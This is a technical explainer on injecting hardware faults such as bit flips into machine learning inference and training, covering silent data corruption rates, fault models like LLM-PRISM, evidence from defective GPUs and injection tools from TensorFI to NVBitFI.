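# Injecting faults into machine learning pipelines at inference, training and gradient computation

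## The stages of a machine learning pipeline and the faults that can enter them

Fault injection means deliberately corrupting a value or an operation in a running system and observing the effect. In a machine learning system, the value is usually one number in a tensor (an array such as a layer's weights or outputs), and the corruption is often a single flipped bit. The technique is much older than today's neural networks. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a widely adopted way to assess a system's reliability and security. The survey defines a fault as a root cause and a failure as an incident in which the service deviates from correct behaviour. Many faults never lead to a failure, and fault injection is largely a way to find out which ones do.

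Reliability engineers inject errors to learn whether their monitoring would catch a real one. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance (2026) added errors of known size to operations such as matrix multiplication to measure how sensitive their detector was. Accelerator designers work at the circuit level. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports three million simulator-hours of faults injected into the logic gates of a model of a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that trains most large models). Security researchers study the same bit flips but assume an attacker can choose which bit to flip. They care about the worst flip, whereas reliability engineers care mostly about typical flips and how often they occur.

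### One training step

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, give the order for Meta's large language models: forward and backward computation on each group of GPUs, then an exchange of gradients between groups, then the optimizer. In more detail:

1. **Forward pass.** Each layer computes its output from its input and its weights. The system keeps many of these inputs in memory, because the backward pass needs them.
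2. **Loss.** A single number measures how far the final output lies from the target.
3. **Backward pass.** Working from the last layer to the first, each layer receives the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. From that it computes an input gradient, which it passes to the layer before it, and a weight gradient, which the optimizer will use.
4. **Gradient aggregation.** Devices that train copies of the same model average their weight gradients, so that every copy makes the same update.
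5. **Clipping.** If the overall size (norm) of the gradient exceeds a limit, the system scales all of it down by one common factor.
6. **Optimizer update.** The optimizer changes the weights, using the gradient and usually also its own running averages of past gradients.

Inference keeps only the forward pass, and the weights stay fixed.

For a linear layer y = Wx, write L for the loss and g for the gradient of L with respect to y. The chain rule then gives

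- input gradient: ∂L/∂x = Wᵀg
- weight gradient: ∂L/∂W = g xᵀ

In these two formulas, an error in g affects both gradients, while an error in the stored input x affects only the weight gradient. An error in the input gradient does not affect the weight gradient of the same layer.

For example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), let x = (2, 1), and let the target be t = (3, 7) with the squared-error loss L = ½‖y − t‖². Without a fault, y = (4, 5), L = 2.5 and g = y − t = (1, −2). The input gradient is (−5, 4) and the weight gradient has the rows (2, 1) and (−4, −2). Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves W to the rows (0.8, 1.9) and (3.4, −0.8). Each fault below flips a particular exponent bit in one value, which multiplies that value by 16.

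| Corrupted value | What else changes in this step | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Output y₁, 4 → 64 | L = 1862.5; g = (61, −2); input gradient (55, 124); top row of weight gradient (122, 61) | Top row of W is (−11.2, −4.1); earlier layers also get wrong updates |
| Loss, 2.5 → 40 | Nothing, since g comes from y and not from the value of L | A false point on the loss curve |
| Output gradient g₂, −2 → −32 | Input gradient (−95, 34); bottom row of weight gradient (−64, −32) | Bottom row of W is (9.4, 2.2); earlier layers also get wrong updates |
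| Stored input x₁, 2 → 32, after the forward pass | Left column of weight gradient (32, −64) | Left column of W is (−2.2, 9.4) |
| Input gradient, −5 → −80 | Gradients of earlier layers only | Wrong weights in earlier layers |
| Weight gradient, 2 → 32 | Nothing else | One weight is −2.2 instead of 0.8 |
| Updated weight, 3.4 → 54.4 | Nothing else | A wrong weight in every later step, until training corrects it or engineers restore a saved copy |

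The fault in the stored-input row has occurred in practice. In one of the incidents that Lei and colleagues traced, one bit of a number saved during the forward pass changed before the backward pass read it.

Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, summarise the difference between stages by saying that training consumes and discards an activation error (an error in a layer's output), whereas a weight-gradient error goes directly into the model's parameters. This is a useful first approximation, but in the first row of the table, the corrupted output is gone by the end of the step and still leaves two weights much further from their correct values than the corrupted weight gradient leaves one. The squared-error loss causes much of this error. Language models normally train on cross-entropy loss, whose gradient for each output score lies between −1 and 1, so even a wildly wrong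 score cannot produce a gradient of 61 at the output.

Aggregation spreads an error while diluting it. Suppose four devices hold copies of the layer and, for simplicity, all compute the same gradient, except that one of them has 32 in place of 2. The average is 9.5, and all four copies make the same wrong update, so comparing them afterwards would not reveal the error. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in production systems, where one corrupted gradient can contaminate every worker's update and the mixing hides its source. If the bad value is NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation), averaging does not dilute it, because any sum that includes NaN is NaN.

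Clipping limits the damage from a corrupted gradient entry, but it also shrinks the correct entries. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) uses a clipping limit of 1.0 in its experiments. The fault-free gradient in the example has a norm of 5, so clipping at that limit divides every entry by 5 and the first entry becomes 0.4. If a fault changes the first entry to 32 before clipping, the norm rises to about 32.3. Clipping then reduces the corrupted entry to 0.99, which is tolerable, but it also divides the three correct entries by 32.3, so the layer learns almost nothing from them in that step. An optimizer such as Adam can also carry the error into later steps, because its running averages now include the bad gradient.

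Faults have simpler effects during inference than during training. A wrong activation affects the request in progress, while a wrong weight affects every request that uses it until someone reloads the model, since no later training step will correct it. But language models feed each token they generate back in as input, so one wrong token can alter the rest of the answer.

### What a flipped bit does to a number

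How far a value moves depends on which of its bits flips. A floating-point number has a sign bit s, an exponent field E and a mantissa field M of m bits, and for ordinary values

value = (−1)ˢ × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M/2ᵐ)

where the bias is a constant that allows negative powers of two. The exponent sets the scale and the mantissa fills in the digits. Formats differ in how they divide their bits. FP16 and bfloat16 both use 16 bits, but bfloat16 gives up precision for range. FP8 comes in two common variants, E4M3 and E5M2, named after their exponent and mantissa widths.

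Take 0.75, which is 1.5 × 2⁻¹. In bfloat16 the bias is 127, so the exponent field holds 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping its top bit gives 11111110, or 254, and the number becomes 1.5 × 2¹²⁷. The same three flips in each format give:

| Format | Sign, exponent, mantissa bits | Largest finite value | Sign bit flipped | Lowest mantissa bit flipped | Top exponent bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
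| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | −0.75 | 0.7505 | 49,152 |
| bfloat16 | 1, 8, 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | −0.75 | 0.7539 | 2.6 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 E4M3 | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | −0.75 | 0.8125 | 192 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | −0.75 | 0.875 | 49,152 |

The wide range that makes bfloat16 convenient for training also makes its top exponent bit the most dangerous one in the table. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 increases a number's magnitude, and flipping it from 1 to 0 decreases it. The top exponent bit is 0 for any value smaller than 2 in magnitude, so flipping it makes most weights and gradients larger. If a bfloat16 value is between 1 and 2 in magnitude, the flip sets all its exponent bits to 1, a pattern the format reserves for infinity and NaN.

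Altenbernd and colleagues tested flips in every bit position while training a 60-million-parameter language model in bfloat16, corrupting inputs to matrix-multiply instructions in one of every ten training iterations. After 1,000 steps, flips in the three highest exponent bits had led to NaN, flips in the next two had raised the evaluation loss, and sign and mantissa flips had made no noticeable difference. The experiment covered one small model, one kind of instruction and a short run, so it does not show that mantissa errors are harmless in general.

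### Kinds of fault and kinds of outcome

Engineers classify hardware faults by how long they last. A transient fault occurs once, for example when a particle of cosmic radiation disturbs a circuit, and the hardware works normally afterwards. A permanent fault is always present. Tyagi and colleagues give the example of a "stuck-at" fault, in which a point in the circuit stays at 0 or 1 whatever the input. An intermittent fault comes and goes, often because a slightly degraded part of the chip has become too slow and produces a wrong value only at certain voltages, temperatures or workloads. Ageing and manufacturing defects missed in testing can cause both permanent and intermittent faults.

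The literature does not distinguish the last two classes consistently. Lei and colleagues call all the incidents they found permanent because each recurred on the same GPU, but also report that the same program did not always go wrong on the same faulty chip. Those faults are intermittent by the definitions used here.

A fault is distinct from its outcome. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways wrong data can show up in training. In a crash, the program terminates abnormally. In a detected unrecoverable error, a hardware or software check catches the problem and stops the run. In silent data corruption (SDC), nothing detects the error and the computation continues with a wrong result. Injection studies need a fourth category, the masked fault, whose effect disappears before it reaches whatever the experimenter measures. For instance, if an activation function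 replaces every negative number with zero, a fault that changes its input from −3 to −48 does not change its output.

The category a fault falls into can depend on whether one looks at its origin or its symptoms. Zheng and colleagues describe a training job in which a defective GPU silently corrupted a count of tokens. A later operation failed because two tensors no longer matched in shape, and the job stopped with an error message that pointed to correct code. The fault was SDC, but it looked like a software bug to the engineers on duty.

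These faults occur even on data-centre chips whose memory has error-correcting codes (ECC). ECC stores a few redundant bits next to each piece of data and checks that they still agree when the data is read. Altenbernd and colleagues explain that the common type can correct one flipped bit and detect two. This check only detects changes made after the data was stored. If a faulty multiplier computes 3 × 4 as 13, the memory stores 13 with matching redundant bits, and every later check passes. Arithmetic needs a separate check, such as repeating the calculation or comparing it with a checksum. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues found no correlation between the ECC error counts of their defective GPUs and the corruption.

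It is less clear whether memory can cause SDC. Zheng and colleagues rule it out because ECC protects memory. Lei and colleagues, also at ByteDance, attribute the changed number in the stored-input incident to a GPU memory fault that did not trigger ECC. They saw no corruption from communication between devices, and suggest this is because links have several layers of checks while arithmetic units have few.

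### How often silent corruption occurs in large training runs

The best-known figures come from Google and Meta. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, states that SDC events could be expected to affect training "every week or two" at its training scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report, as cited by Tyagi and colleagues and by Altenbernd and colleagues, attributes six unplanned interruptions in 54 days to SDC, or one every nine days, on about 16,000 GPUs.

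Newer figures are more detailed, but they do not all count the same thing. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a system that immediately repeats any training step with suspicious metrics. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those turned out to involve hardware corruption, or roughly one step in 6,700 overall. Salpekar and colleagues list 37 interruptions under "numerics/silent data corruption" in a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, or 5.5% of all unexpected interruptions. Engineers traced the 37 to seven hosts. This category is broader than the Llama 3 count because it includes NaN errors, so the higher share does not prove that the hardware got worse.

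A more basic weakness of counting interruptions is that it misses corruption that doesn't interrupt training. Lei and colleagues ran their detector during 35 million GPU-hours of production training and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of these incidents had shown up as a training failure. The 18 incidents work out to one per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on a job with 10,000 GPUs. This rate is close to Google's early estimate, although the chips and detection methods differ. It is a lower bound, since the detector did not cover every operation and missed at least one other faulty GPU.

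At these rates, faults are a regular nuisance for a large developer, but a researcher with a single GPU would wait a couple of centuries for one. This is the practical reason to inject faults instead, and it means that injected faults usually occur far more often than real ones. Altenbernd and colleagues, who corrupted one training iteration in ten, say that their injection rates exceed those reported for large systems and that readers should treat the experiments as stress tests.

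## Choosing the fault to imitate

An injected error imitates a physical one, so an experimenter must first decide which physical fault to imitate. A fault model records that decision by specifying the physical cause, where the wrong value appears, how many numbers change and in which bits, how often the error occurs, and how long it lasts.

The settings of a fault model depend on the question the experiment is meant to answer. To test whether a cosmic-ray strike could spoil a training run, an experimenter can corrupt one operation at a random moment, which is enough because the hardware works normally afterwards. To test how a worn GPU affects a run that lasts for weeks, the experimenter has to inject errors repeatedly on the same device. A security researcher who wants to know how much harm a single weight bit could do to a deployed model doesn't need an error rate, because the fault is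 a specific stored bit that is flipped and stays flipped.

An answer to one of these questions may not apply to another. Tyagi and colleagues criticize earlier studies of training for this reason. Those studies typically flipped one bit once and checked whether the run recovered. But a defective GPU can keep corrupting the same run for as long as it stays in the cluster.

### Single bits and larger patterns

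The simplest fault model flips one random bit in one random number. It takes little compute, and with enough repetitions it shows which bits and which parts of a model are sensitive. Altenbernd and colleagues use a more restricted version to imitate an intermittent fault in a GPU's arithmetic. Their injector flips a bit in an input register just before a matrix-multiply instruction runs and restores the register afterwards, so the stored data stay correct and only the result is wrong. They chose matrix multiplication because it takes 42.8% to 96.6% of the running time of language-model workloads. They also varied how often the fault occurred, from every training step to one step in 1,000, and how long it lasted, from one to nine consecutive steps.

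A single wrong bit inside the hardware often becomes many wrong numbers in the output. Each entry of a matrix product C = AB is a sum:

c_ij = Σₖ a_ik b_kj

In the product C = AB, if a_ik is wrong by δ, then c_ij is wrong by δ·b_kj for every j, so the error affects a whole row of C. An error in an entry of B affects a whole column in the same way. Only an error in the running sum for c_ij stays in one entry. GPUs divide a large product among many circuits, so a wrong copy of a_ik may affect only part of the row.

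*Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* (Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues, 2022) takes its fault model for image classifiers from neutron-beam tests and circuit simulations. In these, one transient fault typically corrupted several outputs of a layer, arranged in a line, in a block or at random. The paper calls the single-bit model naive and unrealistic for errors at a layer's output, and reports that injecting single bit flips during training made no difference to the network. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) likewise cites beam experiments in which radiation corrupted contiguous rectangles of an output tensor.

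Corrupting many numbers does not by itself make an injection realistic. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 random elements of a tensor, on one GPU and in 1% of training steps. Using the same settings everywhere suited the paper's aim of comparing the computations inside a Transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model. But in a 16-bit format, four random bits include the top exponent bit, the most destructive one to flip, a quarter of the time. About 25,000 numbers therefore have that bit flipped at once, and it is hard to think of a hardware defect that would do this.

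*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* reports measured frequencies that can replace random choices of which fault to inject. Its simulated gate defects caused about 25,000 cases of silent corruption in 63 small test programs, with 600 million wrong values in total. Of these, 50.68% were zero, 1.01% were NaN or infinity, and the rest were other wrong numbers. Single-bit flips accounted for less than 40% of that last group, and low-order bits flipped more often than exponent bits. The wrong values also recurred at regular intervals in memory, probably because a GPU runs threads in groups of 32 that share circuits.

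These percentages count wrong values, not defects, so a defect that corrupts many values counts far more than one that corrupts a single value. Defects in control circuits often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one streaming multiprocessor (SM), one of the many processor blocks in a GPU. The share of zeros is high partly because output memory started out filled with zeros, so a skipped write left a zero behind. Training software reuses memory, so the same defect might leave old numbers there instead.

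### Replaying hardware errors with LLM-PRISM

LLM-PRISM, a method from Tyagi and colleagues at NVIDIA and the University of Rochester, injects errors from simulated hardware into real training runs. It simulates the chip at register-transfer level (RTL), which describes the circuits in enough detail to follow signals from one clock cycle to the next. Simulating a whole training run this way would take far too long, so the method has two stages.

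In the first stage, the researchers recorded computations from a training workload and replayed them through simulated parts of an NVIDIA H100 GPU, including the tensor cores (circuits specialised for matrix multiplication), the general arithmetic units, the registers and the caches. They injected one stuck-at fault at a time, choosing locations in proportion to each unit's silicon area. They then compared the output with the correct one to get an error signature, which describes which bits changed, how far off the numbers were, and how the wrong numbers were arranged. They collected over 6,000 signatures and used only those from faults that escaped the chip's own error detection.

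Tyagi and colleagues give three examples of faults that produced different error patterns. A stuck bit in a tensor core produced 3 × 3 patches of wrong numbers, all with the same bit flipped. A stuck output bit in an arithmetic unit left most results correct but produced occasional large outliers. A fault in a cache line corrupted an entire row of a matrix, mostly in the high-order bits.

The second stage reproduces these patterns in tensors during real training on H100s, using a modified version of Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training framework. Seven parameters describe each fault:

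| Parameter | What it specifies | During a run |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | The faulty GPU, by its number in the training job | Constant |
| Starting step | When the defect becomes active | Constant |
| Error rate | The probability of a visible error in each step | Constant |
| Training phase | Forward output, input gradient or weight gradient | New random draw |
| Layer | The part of the model that receives the error | New random draw |
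| Fault density | The share of wrong numbers within a tile, a block of the matrix that the GPU computes as a unit | Random tile, with a pattern based on the signatures |
| Bit profile | Which bits flip, and how many | New draw from the signatures |

The first three parameters stay constant and the others change because a defect stays on one chip while different work passes through it. Each of the three phases is equally likely to be drawn, so a fault is twice as likely to fall in backward computation as in forward computation. This matches a linear layer, where the forward pass needs one matrix product and the backward pass needs two, one for each gradient.

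The LLM-PRISM paper lists the phase among the parameters that vary during training, but it also compares outcomes by phase, which suggests that at least some runs kept to a single phase. Its bit profile gives single-bit flips more weight than multi-bit patterns, whereas *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, which has several of the same authors, found that single-bit flips were in the minority. Resampling the bit profile may also make errors look more random than real ones. A wire stuck at 1 can only turn a 0 into a 1, so its errors may push numbers in a consistent direction, while resampled flips partly cancel out.

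### One error rate for permanent and intermittent faults

A permanent defect does not always produce a wrong answer. A wire stuck at 1 does no harm when the correct signal is also 1, and many operations never use that wire. In software, such a defect looks intermittent. Tyagi and colleagues therefore describe both permanent and intermittent faults with one number, r, the probability that the defect causes a visible error in a given training step. At each eligible step, the injector independently corrupts a tensor with probability r. With r = 1 it corrupts every eligible step, and with r = 0.01 it corrupts one in 100 on average.

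This model's weakness is that its draws are independent. The conditions that trigger a real intermittent fault often stay similar from one step to the next, so errors can come in bursts. Altenbernd and colleagues set duration separately, which lets them represent bursts that a single r cannot.

Choosing a realistic r is also hard. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports checks inside thousands of training workloads on machine-learning chips already known to be defective. The median was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checked time, or about one every 1,100 hours. If a training step takes ten seconds, r is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The lowest rate Tyagi and colleagues name in their results is 0.001, about 400 times higher. Their highest rates represent a badly damaged chip, and a typical defective chip would rarely disturb a run as short as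 theirs.

The experiments consist of 7,664 complete training runs, 4,681 with the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and 2,983 with the 355-million-parameter version. Each run used 16 H100s and one of three number formats (FP16, bfloat16 or FP8), with faults beginning at step 2,571, 5,142 or 7,713. Both models are tiny by current standards. The researchers accepted this so that they could complete thousands of runs, and they say that larger models may behave differently.

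They also assume at most one defect per run. This makes damage easy to attribute, and they argue that defects rarely interact at realistic fault rates. That is surely right for a job on 16 GPUs. But the Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that Salpekar and colleagues described had seven hosts with numerical faults, so a very large run can have several defects, though perhaps not at the same time.

### What 23 defective GPUs did

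Simulated defects are useful only to the extent that they resemble real ones. The best available check is to compare them with the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues collected from ByteDance's production cluster. Thirteen had interrupted training jobs, and the other ten had failed offline tests that used production workloads.

For each GPU, the researchers identified the first kernel (a program that runs one operation on a GPU) to produce a wrong result. The counts below correspond to the percentages they reported. The last column is based on what each kind of kernel normally computes.

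| Kernel with the first detected error | GPUs | Share | Includes matrix multiplication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone matrix multiplication | 4 | 17.3% | Yes |
| Mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token to a few sub-networks | 4 | 17.3% | Yes |
| Attention | 3 | 13.0% | Yes |
| Linear layer | 2 | 8.7% | Yes |
| Normalization | 2 | 8.7% | No |
| Scatter, which writes values to computed positions | 2 | 8.7% | No |
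| Mean | 2 | 8.7% | No |
| Other fused kernel | 2 | 8.7% | Unclear |
| Internally developed kernel | 2 | 8.7% | Unclear |

The 17.3% figure understates the role of matrix multiplication, because 13 of the 23 GPUs first went wrong in kernels that include it. But those kernels also do other things, such as exponentials in attention and routing in mixture-of-experts layers, and the table does not show which part failed. At least six GPUs first went wrong in an operation with no matrix multiplication.

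Of the four GPUs with errors in stand-alone matrix multiplication, three gave wrong results in 32-bit arithmetic on the general-purpose cores and three in 64-bit arithmetic. Two also failed in the tensor cores' TF32 and 8-bit integer modes. All four computed correctly in bfloat16 and FP16 on the tensor cores, the modes used for most of the computation in training. Zheng and colleagues suggest that high-precision units fail more often because they are larger and more complex. Four GPUs are too few to show that 16-bit tensor cores are safe, but they show that a chip can fail in one precision and work in another.

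The errors also depended on the data. In a test of three defective GPUs, two gave wrong 32-bit results for every range of input values, while the third failed only within certain ranges. One GPU's errors were smaller than 0.001, so later operations could easily hide them, while others were enormous.

Frequency varied even more. The researchers repeated the computation that had triggered the alarm, with the same inputs and a fixed order of operations, and counted how often the result was wrong. The worst GPUs failed every time, while the mildest had an error rate of 10⁻⁶ %, or one failure in 100 million repetitions. These rates are not directly comparable with r, which refers to a training step, but they show that no single value could represent defective GPUs in general.

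Some faults develop after manufacture. A quarter of the confirmed cases appeared during testing before deployment, another quarter within the first two months, 10% within six months, and 40% after around a year. The likely cause, according to the vendor's analysis, is gradual change in electrical resistance under heavy use. This supports LLM-PRISM's choice to start faults in the middle of a run. A constant error rate is less realistic, because Zheng and colleagues found that errors usually became more frequent after they began.

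Synthetic tests missed over 60% of the defective devices. Standard hardware diagnostics found 30%, a stress test called GPU-Burn found 20%, and a tool that searches for inputs especially likely to expose defects found 37.5%. A GPU that passes hours of stress tests can still fail on the kernel and values of a real job.

This sample has its own bias, since it contains only GPUs that production workloads exposed as faulty and so misses defects that such workloads seldom trigger. Measuring a fault can also change it. Error rates on two of the GPUs fell under heavy monitoring, presumably because the monitoring altered the timing.

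### What this means for simpler fault models

Restricting injection to matrix multiplication is defensible for transient faults, because matrix multiplication takes up most of the running time and is therefore the operation most likely to be running when a particle strikes. It is less defensible for defective GPUs, since at least a quarter of ByteDance's sample first failed in other operations. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), which studied training on unhealthy machines from a production fleet, provides similar evidence. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, its attempts to catch the errors with checksums on matrix multiplication mostly failed, which suggests that the faults lay outside the matrix units. An experiment limited to matrix multiplication can show how training responds to errors in that operation, but it cannot estimate the total risk from defective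 hardware.

Random flips in the outputs of matrix multiplications do not reproduce some kinds of fault. A wrong index in a scatter operation can send data to the wrong place or crash the program, whereas a wrong number in a matrix product usually remains one number among millions.

Uniformly random bits distort the result in another way. Let D(b) be the average damage from flipping bit b, and p(b) the probability that a flip caused by the hardware affects that bit. For single flips,

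expected damage = Σ_b p(b) D(b)

A uniform model assumes that a flip is equally likely to hit any of the 16 bits in a bfloat16 number, so half of all flips land in the eight exponent bits. In Altenbernd and colleagues' test, flips in the top three exponent bits led to NaN. If such flips were always fatal, 3/16 of flips, or 19%, would be fatal under the uniform model. If a real defect hit each of those three bits in only 1% of cases, 3% would be fatal. Readers can substitute better probabilities later if a study reports damage separately for each bit, but not if it reports only an overall average from random flips. This correction doesn't work for multi-bit errors, because the combined effect of several flips is not the sum of their separate effects.

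The choice of fault also affects how well a protection method appears to work. Zheng and colleagues tested a detector that checks for extreme values in the optimizer's running averages. It caught 50% of the real defective GPUs but only 33% of faults injected by altering tensor values. Some of the gap probably comes from how the GPUs were selected, since many of the real ones were found because they caused visible problems.

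### A worked example

Suppose we want to know whether one ageing GPU with a faulty tensor core can degrade a small language model without stopping its training. The model is the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, trained in bfloat16 for 10,000 steps on 16 GPUs. The fault model below follows the structure of LLM-PRISM, but keeps the same bit stuck throughout the run.

| Element of the fault model | Setting |
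|---|---|
| Physical cause | One tensor-core wire stuck at 1, which affects the output only under some conditions |
| Device | GPU number 5, throughout the run |
| Starting step | 5,142 |
| Error rate | r = 0.01, with an independent draw at each step |
| Duration | One tensor in one step |
| Phase | Forward output, input gradient or weight gradient, with equal probability |
| Layer | Any of the 12 layers, with equal probability, in a linear operation |
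| Elements | One 3 × 3 patch at a random position in the output matrix |
| Bits | The exponent bit with place value 4, set to 1 in all nine numbers |
| Left untouched | Stored weights, optimizer state and all other GPUs |
| Reference | A fault-free run with the same random seed and data order |

The injector sets the bit to 1 instead of flipping it, because it imitates a wire stuck at 1. The fault therefore changes only numbers in which that bit is 0. The exponent field of 0.75 is 01111110, where the bit with place value 4 is already 1, so the number does not change. The exponent field of 0.01 is 01111000, or 120, and setting the bit raises it to 124, which multiplies the number by 2⁴ to give about 0.16. In a patch that contains both kinds of number, the defect corrupts only some of them.

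About 4,860 steps remain from step 5,142 to the end, so the injector will act in roughly 49 of them. Each time, it will directly alter at most nine numbers, and the errors will then spread through later computation. At the rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ estimated above for a typical defective chip, the same steps would contain 0.012 errors on average, and about 99 runs in 100 would contain none. Setting r to 0.01 makes the experiment practical, but it represents a chip in much worse condition. Repeating the run with several random seeds and at r = 0.001 and r = 0.1 would show how strongly the answer depends on that choice.

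## Making the fault land in the intended stage and layer

The fault model in the previous section specifies a stage, a layer, a patch of nine numbers and a bit, but the injector still has to find that place in a running program. One layer output in the Python code may come from several GPU kernels and millions of machine instructions, and the same line of code may run several times in one training step. The experimenter therefore has to choose the level at which to inject the fault, then check that it hit the intended place.

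### Five levels of injection

| Level | What the experimenter can choose | How closely it imitates a hardware fault | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework tensor | Training step, layer, tensor, element and bit | Depends on the error pattern supplied, since the injector changes only finished results | Close to normal running speed |
| Compiler instruction | A point in the program, and an operand or result there | Errors pass through the arithmetic, but not yet in the form a particular chip will run | Needs the program in the compiler's format |
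| GPU instruction | Kernel, instruction, processor, thread, register and bit | Errors pass through the real machine code, but many circuits stay out of reach | Runs on a real GPU with some overhead |
| RTL simulation | Any wire or storage cell in the circuit description | Very close to the chip | Too slow for a whole training run |
| Physical irradiation | The radiation source and the exposure | Real faults, but only the kinds that radiation causes | Needs a particle beam |

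More realistic fault sources generally give less control over where a fault lands. A neutron beam causes real faults, but nobody can aim it at the weight gradient of layer 5. Defective machines have the same drawback. Xia and colleagues point out that *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, which used such machines, could not control where or when the errors occurred.

Injecting faults at the lower levels is too slow for most training experiments. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023) estimate in *MRFI* that hardware-level simulation often takes tens to thousands of times as long as normal execution. Tyagi and colleagues needed about 11,500 hours for their 7,664 training runs, or 1.5 hours per run, even though they injected faults into tensors. A thousandfold slowdown would make each of those runs take two months. Inference experiments take far less time. Tyagi and colleagues report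 that an earlier injection study of language-model inference completed more than 13 million runs in about 4,800 hours, or 1.3 seconds each.

Researchers often combine levels for this reason. LLM-PRISM, for example, combines RTL simulation with tensor-level fault injection. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a GPU-instruction injector to imitate radiation faults. The injector picks a random warp, a group of 32 threads that run together, and replaces the output of one floating-point instruction in all 32 threads with a random value or zero.

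Researchers disagree about whether tensor-level injection is realistic enough. Altenbernd and colleagues rejected it because they argued that such faults do not propagate realistically through the computation. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which model-level injection agreed with measurements on real chips. Realism depends largely on the error pattern. Later operations read only the finished output of a matrix product, so corrupting that output can reproduce a hardware fault's effect on them if the experimenter knows which wrong values the fault would have left there. Without that knowledge, flipping one output bit is a guess at the fault's effect. Tensor-level injection also leaves out faults that crash a kernel or make it take the wrong branch.

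### Tools that work on framework tensors

*TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) presents a fault injector for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework. TensorFlow represented a model as a graph of operations that a program could not change after building it. TensorFI therefore copies the graph and replaces each operation in the copy with a version that can corrupt its own output. For each input, the program runs either the original graph or the copy, so injection doesn't slow the original. A configuration file sets the target operations, the probability of a fault in each, and the kind of fault, such as one flipped bit in one element or in every element.

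TensorFI covers only inference. Chen and colleagues argue that training is usually a one-time process whose result developers can check, while inference runs repeatedly. That argument was reasonable for small classifiers but is weak for language models that train for weeks, since only three of the 18 incidents in ByteDance's production training showed up as a training failure.

PyTorchFI does a similar job for PyTorch, the framework used in most of the studies in this field. It relies on hooks, which are functions that PyTorch calls at fixed points in a computation, such as just after a layer produces its output. According to *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022), the tool keeps a list of positions to corrupt, and after each layer a hook changes the values at the matching positions. The tool can edit weights before the run starts, so it doesn't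 need a hook for them.

Gräfe, Sha and colleagues (2023), in *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models*, extended PyTorchFI into PyTorchALFI, which plans every fault in advance in a matrix with one column per fault. For a fault in a layer's output, the rows give the image within the batch, the layer, the channel, up to three coordinates, and the bit or replacement value. A test with 1,000 images, one pass through the data and two faults per image needs 2,000 columns. The tool saves the matrix, so researchers can apply the same faults to a modified model. It also records each value before and after injection, so they can check directly whether the fault landed. It accepts two kinds of convolution layer and fully connected layers, so it cannot target the matrix products inside attention, which are not separate layers of these types.

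MRFI also uses hooks, but keeps the settings in a configuration tree with the same nested structure as the model. At each layer, a "selector" picks the elements to change and an "error model" computes their new values. An optional "observer" compares the result with a fault-free run. Huang and colleagues preferred hooks to replacing layers because replacing a layer requires knowing how it works internally, which is impractical when users write their own layers.

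*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) introduces LLMFI, a fault injector for language models that works with PyTorch and Hugging Face's Transformers library. The user specifies the kind of fault, where in the model it occurs and when. Timing needs its own setting because a language model runs the same layers again for every token it generates.

### Tools that work on instructions

*BitIR* (2026) injects faults into LLVM IR, an intermediate form that many compilers use between source code and machine code. It flips single bits in instruction results, operands and values related to memory addresses. Because it does this before the compiler adapts the program to a particular GPU, researchers can inject the same logical fault on chips from different manufacturers and compare the outcomes. BitIR tests every site in its injection space instead of sampling, which is feasible for small benchmark programs,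 but a 60-million-parameter model in bfloat16 has 960 million bits in its weights alone. LLTFI (Agarwal, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2022) translates machine learning models from TensorFlow or PyTorch into LLVM IR so that researchers can inject faults at the same level.

Injecting faults at the compiler level is less practical for large models because much of their matrix multiplication runs in NVIDIA's own libraries, which come as machine code with no LLVM IR to modify. NVBit, NVIDIA's instrumentation tool, avoids this problem by inserting code into GPU programs that are already compiled.

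NVBitFI is the standard injector built on NVBit. As *MPGemmFI* (2023) describes it, a profiling run first lists the possible injection sites, and an injection run then corrupts an instruction chosen at random from one of them. For transient faults, NVBitFI can flip one bit or two adjacent bits, or replace a result with a random value or zero. For permanent faults, it flips a random bit in the result of every instruction of one type. *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs* (2022) calls this permanent-fault model simplistic. A real defect would normally affect only the work done on one part of the chip.

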